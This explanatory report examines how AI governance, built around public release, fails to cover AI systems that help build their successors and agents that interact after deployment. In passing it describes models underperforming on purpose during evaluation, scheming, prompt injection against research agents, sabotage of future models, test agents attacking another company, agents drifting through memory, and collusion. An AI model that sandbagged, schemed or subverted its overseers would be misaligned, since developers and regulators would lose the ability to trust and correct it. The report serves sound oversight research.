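# Gaps in the governance of self-improving and interacting AI systems after deployment

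## What deployment means, and how AI systems are governed before and after it

AI governance consists of the company policies, laws, technical standards and legal remedies meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. Most of it developed around the public release of a single new model, so it is poorly suited to two risks. The first is that AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI systems, much of it inside companies before any release. The second is that AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service, increasingly interact with one another, mostly after release and often across several companies' products.

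Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether the users are customers or the developer's own staff. Many people use the word only for public release, and the choice of definition has legal consequences. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to mean more than public or commercial release. A post-deployment risk is one that arises, or becomes visible, only once a system is in use.

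### One model, from training to agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from data collection to updates after deployment. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. Following a single imaginary model through them is the easiest way to see who controls what.

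A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, first collects and cleans a huge amount of text, images and code. Pre-training on this data takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. The process costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost no one outside the company can repeat it as a check. The developer may rent the chips, but it alone controls the data, the tests and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves).

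Next, often before any customer sees the model, the developer's staff start using it. Use of a model only inside the organisation that built it is called internal deployment. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from what customers get. Staff may run a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with any request. They may let it change experimental code, launch training runs and connect to other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions. The developer has full control, and governments and the public generally can't tell which systems are running or for what purpose. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company uses its best model for research,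 this shapes which models it releases later, and when.

For public release, the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that joins several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, content filters and web access. Users decide what to ask, and the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and can change or withdraw the product. If the developer publishes the weights, however, anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards with modest effort and run it where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall it.

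When a developer does not publish a model's weights, other companies' software uses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. If a retailer builds a customer-service chatbot this way, it shares control of the chatbot with the developer. The developer can update the underlying model, while the retailer writes the chatbot's instructions, connects it to customer records and decides who may use it.

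Control is divided further when a model runs as an agent. A software firm builds the agent by adding scaffolding, which is code that gives the model memory, tools and a planning loop. The agent can then work for long stretches with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) describes how responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them alone can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure. In practice, a firm that sees an agent misbehave may be unable to switch it off.

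### Recursive self-improvement and multi-agent systems

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do the next round of improving. Similarly, a machinist can use an old lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate one, then use the new lathe to build the next. The process still needs a machinist, and most of the dispute about the term concerns whether AI development will continue to need people in that role.

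The idea is old. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay that questions what the "self" in the phrase refers to, traces it to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Today's practice is easier to discuss in degrees:

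- AI assists researchers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026 by the company that makes the Claude models, its engineers at first copied short snippets of code out of chatbots, and later used agents that could edit entire files.
- AI leads tasks under supervision. A person sets the goal and judges the result, while the system chooses a method, runs the experiment and perhaps hands parts of it to other agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August.
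- AI builds a successor unaided, from the first design decision to the finished model. Anthropic reserves the name recursive self-improvement for this case and wrote of it in June, "We are not there yet".

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 commentary by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two degrees of recursive self-improvement. In "weak recursion", people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, as smiths used iron tools to make iron. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. The commentary finds ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. A legal commentary in the National Law Review, however, treats recursive self-improvement as already beginning to emerge. The two commentaries probably disagree less about the facts than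 about which degree counts as recursive self-improvement.

The shift from supervised to unaided work may also be hard to notice. Anthropic expects that if staff can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. That would put pressure on a company to review less, and its supervisors could end up deciding very little while they formally remain in charge.

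A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. If a shopper's agent negotiates the price of a sofa with a furniture shop's sales agent, the two form a multi-agent system, even if the firms behind them have never been in contact. Such systems also exist inside AI companies. Kwon and Casper describe arrangements in which one AI system decides which others to call on, with minimal human oversight, so the agents that help build the next model may work as a group.

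### The layers of governance

Five layers of governance bear on these systems, each with a different kind of authority behind it:

- Company policies are developers' own commitments about what they will test and which safeguards they will add as models become more capable; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.
- AI laws turn some of these practices into duties that public authorities can enforce, so far in a small number of jurisdictions.
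- Technical standards offer organisations a common procedure for managing risk, as does the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Monitoring and incident reporting supply facts about systems in use, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts into data on where companies have integrated a model, data on what happens within each application, and data on impacts and incidents.
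- Liability allows injured people to seek compensation afterwards, though it remains unclear how well existing law works where a developer, an application builder, a deployer and a user all had a hand in the harm.

### Why release became the main checkpoint

Kwon and Casper trace the emphasis on release to the regulation of ordinary products. A manufacturer finishes a toaster before selling it, and the danger begins when someone uses it, so it makes sense for legal duties to start when the toaster enters the market. Lawmakers carried over to AI the assumptions that development ends before deployment begins and that risk comes from use outside the company. Release is also the easiest event for outsiders to notice, since users complain, researchers probe the product and journalists write about it, and it is the last moment when a developer can be sure of holding every copy.

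Testing has also focused on the period before deployment. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) calls this the dominant paradigm, in which developers score a trained model on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or on data held back from training. Regulators in some other industries get involved much earlier. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

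Even a careful team that tests one model before release will miss a good deal, partly because developers keep fine-tuning the model and connecting it to new databases after launch. Inside a company, the changes are more or less continuous, and Kwon and Casper note that without release dates or fixed versions there is no natural point at which to repeat the assessment.

New tools also change test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that testers can't predict the size of the gap from results in one format. A model that looks safe when it answers multiple-choice questions may look different when it runs as an agent. Testing before release can address part of this problem, and the paper recommends testing in the full range of set-ups that developers and deployers intend to use. Those tests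 still wouldn't cover tools that someone adds a year later.

Interactions with other agents are harder to test, because when a test is run, most of those agents either don't exist yet or belong to someone else. Kwon and Casper warn that several systems together can produce behaviour that none of them would show alone. If a system can call on other systems, modify their code and start training runs, testers will struggle even to define the boundaries of the system they are testing.

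Testers also have to guess how people will use a model, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) stresses, and they run too few conversations to reliably catch rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and if each of them held a single conversation, the failure would occur about 700 times a week. Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Because products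 in health care, finance and education rely on a small number of models, one undetected fault can appear in all three sectors at once.

Tests have become less reliable even for the behaviour they cover. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability during evaluation. A good test result may therefore not show how a model behaves in real use.

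### The case for checks before release

When a harm can't be undone, checks before release may well deserve priority over anything that comes later, and published weights are the clearest case. Casper and Mindermann note that the risks of a model with published weights spread across borders irreversibly, and that the safeguard hardest to remove afterwards is careful filtering of the training data, which a developer has to do before the model exists. Tests before release also led several developers to add safeguards to new models in 2025, because the tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Repairs after deployment disrupt everyone who depends on a system, and Bengio and colleagues judge that the measures now available have limited effect.

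This argument is strong for open weights and for dangerous biological knowledge. It has less force for risks from later updates or encounters between agents, which can't be tested on release day because they haven't happened yet. Casper and Mindermann themselves, citing growing misuse and malfunction, now treat society's ability to absorb failures as a separate research priority because prevention alone has proved insufficient. Release also may not be the irreversible step. If staff let an unreleased model work on training its successor, that step may come months before the public hears of either model. Stix and colleagues therefore want developers to test for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, before using a model internally.

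### Four questions for any safeguard

Most governance frameworks assume that a human can observe, evaluate and intervene, as the commentary in the National Law Review observes. Whether that holds for a given safeguard, before release or after it, comes down to four questions:

1. Does a rule apply? Where duties begin only when a company places a product on the market, a model that only its own staff use may fall outside them.
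2. Can anyone observe the system? CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Even an invited evaluator can publish only so much: when the non-profit METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, Salvaggio reports.
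3. Must anyone report? An employee, a cloud provider or a customer may see a failure clearly and have no duty to tell a regulator or the other companies at risk.
4. Can anyone intervene in time? Somebody needs both the authority and the technical means to stop a system before the harm is done, and needs to know that there is something to stop; when OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI noticed only after a target had begun tracking the attack.

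The questions are linked because people cannot report what they have not observed, and a late report leaves little chance to intervene. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with internal deployment, in which regulators need information before they can oversee a system, but only oversight could compel the company to provide it.

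## How AI systems improve AI systems

Developers improve AI models mostly by trial and error. They come up with an idea, write the code, use computing power to test it, study the results, and build what worked into the next model. AI systems now do some of the work at each step. How much this speeds up progress depends on the parts of the process still limited by people, chips or waiting time.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a research system made up of agents, people, automated tests and computers can improve itself recursively. This doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. Heavier use of AI doesn't by itself demonstrate recursive improvement, because a better component doesn't necessarily make the whole system better at research.

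### The research loop

Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn more from the same texts if it saw the easy ones first.

A language model can produce dozens of research ideas in minutes and look up who has tried them before. The scarce skill is judging which ideas deserve an expensive test, an ability researchers call taste. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) review mixed evidence on whether AI systems have it. One study found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, while another found AI systems weak both at choosing ideas and at carrying them out.

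Next the team needs code that ranks the texts by difficulty and feeds them to the training run in that order. AI does more of the work at this step than at any other. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) predicted that companies would soon delegate such work to agents, because AI progress comes mainly from experiments, experiments need many prototypes, and a prototype is often easy to specify and check. People still have to review the code and find obscure faults. Cunningham and colleagues summarise developers' own test reports, in which models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who get 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but solve few complex debugging problems.

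For the experiment, the team trains several small models, half of them on sorted texts. An agent can launch the runs overnight, notice a crash and restart the job, but it can't add more chips. Experiments already take up most of companies' research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI in 2024 used 90% of its research computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A team with ten times as many ideas to test may therefore just get a longer queue. AI can shorten the queue somewhat by making the code more efficient. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It is designed to improve algorithms, including ones for training the models it runs on.

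After an experiment, an agent can plot the results, run the statistics and draft a summary. It is harder to decide whether an apparent improvement is real, whether the test measured the right thing, and what to try next.

If sorting the texts helped, the company adds the method to the many others it will use to train its next large model. AI systems also produce some of the training data. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that it "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which one model helps generate training data for the next. However good its methods and data are, the company still has to wait for the final training run. Researchers then use the new model as a research assistant, and the cycle starts again.

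*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the most direct test of how far agents get through this loop alone. Researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions gave frontier agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power per question, and the papers' original authors graded the output. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on one answer may grade a different one harshly. Still, the result fits the picture above, in which code is much easier to hand over to agents than judgement.

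### What a partial speed-up is worth

When AI speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest alone, the rest soon dominates. If a share f of the work goes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up 80 days of a 100-day project tenfold, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster (f = 0.8, s = 10). Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the other 20 days, so the project can't become more than 5 times faster, however large s is.

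Past a certain point, increasing the share of the work that AI can do (f) raises the overall gain more than increasing its speed at that work (s). Doubling s from 10 to 20 lifts the gain from 3.6 to about 4.2, while raising f from 0.8 to 0.9 instead lifts it to about 5.3. Forecasters of AI progress can therefore learn more from the tasks that AI can't yet do than from its speed at the tasks it can.

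The formula assumes that the team will keep working the same way, but it probably won't. If writing code takes almost no effort, researchers can analyse each experiment more thoroughly, or do a lot of extra programming so that each experiment needs less compute. It is unclear how far extra labour can replace scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues mention one attempt to estimate this, by Whitfill and Wu, but its results were inconclusive.

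A similar limit can apply to the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. As that part needs fewer resources, the other accounts for nearly all of the resources used, and progress stalls after what they call a growth spurt. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, if the low-level routines that run calculations on a chip are already 50% efficient, their efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check.

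### Why a share of code is not a share of research

The quantity f is a share of the time that the whole research process used to take. The figures that companies publish don't measure this, although people often read them that way. Anthropic, for example, reported in a June 2026 essay that Claude accounted for over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, but writing code was only part of the research process. If engineers had spent 30% of the time writing code, and AI took over 80% of the writing, f would be 0.24 and the overall gain could never exceed a factor of about 1.3.

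Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. A thousand routine lines may have taken an engineer less time than one subtle correction, and someone still has to review what the AI writes. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Many of those lines would never have been written without AI, so they can't be counted as work that AI took over from engineers.

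Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This figure comes somewhat closer to f because it counts tasks. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise (Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). The figure therefore leaves out the time people spend choosing tasks, supervising them and waiting for experiments. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

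OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

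The speed-up factor s is hardly better known. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In an update a year later, METR (2026) thought it likely that AI now made developers faster, but called its new data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

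Surveys produce larger estimates. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain for its model Claude Mythos Preview. By October 2026, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model estimated their own gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. There are good reasons to doubt such estimates. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

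### When the gains feed the next round

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up, whereas in recursive self-improvement the gains would compound. But ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, which works against compounding. Economists have long observed this effect in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

A small growth model sets the two effects against each other. Let S be the level of a company's software, meaning how much capability it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort rises in step with S. The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to

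S^(a − b)

where a is the return to research effort and b is the rising difficulty of ideas. When S doubles, the research effort doubles with it, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^a. The remaining ideas are harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^b. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if a is greater than b. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months:

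| a − b | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −0.2 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. No real process can reach infinity, so a shortage of chips, data or something else would have to interrupt the growth first. It is unclear how far capabilities would advance before then.

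The model is based on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt to AI. They cite historical studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and Daniel Eth. These studies found that progress would not accelerate by itself unless better AI also fed back into research. If it does, whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of a to b, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate from two growth rates. According to figures from the research institute Epoch AI, algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. Research effort, measured as staff and experimental computing, has also roughly tripled each year. If both triple, the ratio is 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown.

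However, AI currently does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents launched. On that estimate, the feedback loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, though they think it is getting stronger.

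This calibration is very sensitive to its inputs, according to the paper, which also cites a newer estimate, covering every stage of model development, that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the present 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now rising much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher.

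The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of about 1.7. He still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The gap between the two results probably shows how poor the data are.

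Some limits would remain even after full automation. A million artificial researchers can't finish a chain of experiments a million times faster if each experiment depends on the result of the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report on this problem by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI. According to the report's title, such constraints could delay a technological singularity. The acceleration might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets better at optimising algorithms and other easily checked work, while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improve much more slowly. This would only partly ease safety concerns, because they count coding and mathematics among the easily checked tasks, and progress in those can still be dangerous.

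### What METR measured inside Anthropic

Most of the numbers so far come from companies' reports about themselves. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

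Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It considered two explanations for that lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

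METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress would have sped up to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom contributed on its own.

Amdahl's law can roughly reconcile the overall gain of 1.9 with the staff's claims of a 12-fold gain. A real 12-fold gain on only part of the process would produce an overall gain of 1.9 if that part had originally taken about 52% of the total time. Staff could therefore honestly feel 12 times as productive in a company that moves about twice as fast. The calculation doesn't show that the 12-fold figure is right, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself treated the polls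 as very weak evidence.

METR also named weaknesses in its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't do much better without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

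Some readers think the doubled rate means that the loop is close to sustaining itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues from a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Hyperdimensional raises two objections. First, people probably specified most of the "well-specified tasks" on which METR found progress. Second, although training compute didn't accelerate, companies have enormously increased inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, and Anthropic's AI assistants run on it.

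The point about inference compute is the stronger of the two. Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining only if it continues without any growth in people or chips from outside, and Anthropic had more chips, at least. Its doubled pace therefore doesn't show that a exceeds b, though it does show that progress can speed up considerably while people still choose the tasks. A company that hasn't automated its researchers could still see sudden acceleration, a possibility that METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking.

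Better data would settle some of this. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper of October 2026, propose a taxonomy for sorting the activities by which AI contributes to its own improvement. They found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting, from frontier developers to hardware vendors, on any of the following:

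- the share of research work that AI has automated
- the computing power that goes to experiments under AI direction
- how far improvements in new models trace back to ideas from AI

The last figure would probably be the most informative. A company could automate nearly all of its coding and still depend on people for every important idea, and its published code statistics would look the same if AI systems supplied those ideas instead.

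Researchers in China have proposed a scale for AI self-improvement that runs from Level 1, where people largely lead development, to Level 5, where a system improves the way it improves itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes an experiment toward self-improvement. A system called A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of training on a language model with 30 billion weights and used the results of earlier rounds to plan later ones. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that such experiments lead to real self-improvement, which he thinks would also require better hardware and exhaustive real-world testing.

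### Agents that change after release

A more modest kind of self-improvement requires no research department. Agents already in use can change in three ways, two of which don't alter the underlying model.

The simplest way for an AI system to improve itself is through memory. An agent that stores notes on past tasks and reads them before new ones will gradually behave differently. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent notes that customers gave it top ratings whenever it granted a refund. After a few hundred such notes, it may grant refunds to nearly everyone, although nobody changed its instructions or its model. Agents can also write their own tools. An agent that needs to convert a file may write a small program, save it and use it again months later on confidential data that the program isn't fit to handle. A company can also train the model further on records of the model's own work,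 which changes its weights.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied misevolution, their term for such changes going wrong. They found it was widespread, even in agents built on leading models of the time such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some cases the model's safety training weakened as the agent accumulated memories. In others the agent introduced security holes when it created and reused tools.

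Newer models may well resist these effects better than the ones Shao and colleagues tested. Pre-release testing would still be limited, because testers usually examine an agent before it has stored any memories or built any tools. Six months later, the developer's records show no change because the agent runs on the same model version, but its behaviour now depends partly on files the customer holds. Withdrawing the model wouldn't delete those files, and a replacement model might read them and behave the same way.

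Further training is easier to notice because someone has to carry it out, but benchmarks can miss its effects, as they did with the models researchers fine-tuned to sound warm. A company that retrains an agent every week on its most successful conversations could unintentionally cause a similar drift. Whether the retrained agent still counts as the system that was assessed is partly a legal question.

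### From faster research to harm

The most immediate danger is that models improve faster than anyone can evaluate them, and there are already signs of this at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, and at twice the old pace, models would improve as much in that time as they previously did in more than seven months.

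Even evaluators working on site have trouble keeping up with new models. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models behind the acceleration, with training runs that finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Two of the three therefore finished training around the time of METR's eleven-week visit. Anthropic's published estimate of the acceleration was 1.7, but Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so judging the pace from public releases alone would have underestimated it.

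It is less clear whether safety research will speed up as much as other AI research. Hyperdimensional points out that every frontier developer also relies on AI for safety work, such as monitoring agents and strengthening computer security. But if Cunningham and colleagues are right that AI helps most where results are easy to check, safety research may gain less, because no simple score shows whether a model will behave well in an untested situation. One response is to assess a whole company at regular intervals. METR (2026) considers this much more promising for detecting misalignment (the pursuit of aims that nobody intended) than examining a single model at its public release.

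Faults can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to claim success when a task has failed. If it writes training examples for its successor, some will contain false claims of success, and the successor may learn to make them too. If the same model also helped write the tests, they may miss this fault. RAND warned in 2024 that companies that delegate research to agents could lose insight into how their own systems work. If that happened, the people best placed to catch an inherited fault would understand the model less well. The nearest thing to an observed case is laboratory work by Shao and colleagues, in which agents reused faulty tools they had made. That work concerns one agent and its later tasks, though, and it would be a much bigger step for a fault to survive the training of a new model.

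Research agents could also do damage through the access they need for their work. Sarma and colleagues write that AI systems inside laboratories are already a security problem because they have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. An outsider could gain control of such an agent, perhaps by planting instructions in a document it reads, and steal secrets as they could with a compromised employee account. Worse, the attacker could subtly influence the development of future systems, and the effects might surface only after release. A misaligned agent could do the same without an attacker. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of this risk, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

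The access already exists, while Sarma and colleagues present tampering with future models as something a compromised agent could do. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, so the attack is not an example of sabotaged research. But it did involve hundreds of agents inside a frontier developer working together to break into another company's systems.

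## How groups of AI agents fail together

An AI agent can pass every test its developer sets and still do harm when it interacts with other agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with a small driving experiment. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different traffic rules. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned to pull over to the left, which the paper gives as the rule in India. Either model would have done well in a driving test in its own country, but when the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

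*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict how agents will interact. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because anyone who knew both sets of traffic rules could have predicted this failure. But a developer seldom knows what rules another company's agents follow.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

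Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as the two drivers did. This should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, though some decisions must be made too quickly for them to communicate first.

In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome where at least one of them could have done better without leaving the others worse off. This can happen even if every agent serves its user faithfully. An assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant did that, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. Hammond and colleagues also cite simulations in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture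 or a limited capacity for pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Agents collude when they cooperate where people need them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition.

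They also name seven risk factors, which can lead to any of these failures. Systems already in use illustrate most of them:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another doesn't. Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu has adopted generative AI for pricing, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, mention. If a seller's agent there offered a used phone, a buyer's agent couldn't take its word for the phone's condition, so even a sound phone might go unsold.
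- Network effects: the pattern of connections changes how the whole group behaves. On one online forum, bots meant to enrich the discussion ended up talking to one another and sidelined the human members.
- Selection pressures: training, users or markets reward some kinds of behaviour, which then spread. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, the agents respond strongly to social rewards, as Feng, Huang and colleagues found in *MoltNet* (2026).
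- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another can push each other to extremes. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon adjusted to each other's prices until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't rely on each other's promises, or they bind themselves so firmly that nobody calls them back in time. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but trusted its judgement.
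- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among advanced AI agents.
- Multi-agent security: connections between agents give attackers new ways in. An exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook, according to the title of a report cited in *When Agents Talk* (2026).

Several of these examples involve programs much simpler than a language model. They support the claim that interaction is itself a source of risk, but they can't show how much that risk grows or shrinks with more capable agents.

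### How small errors add up

Suppose an insurer handles claims with a chain of 50 agents, each of which gets its step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and a single one spoils the claim, the chance that a claim comes out right is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so about 39% of claims go wrong. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each agent would have to get its step right about 99.98% of the time.

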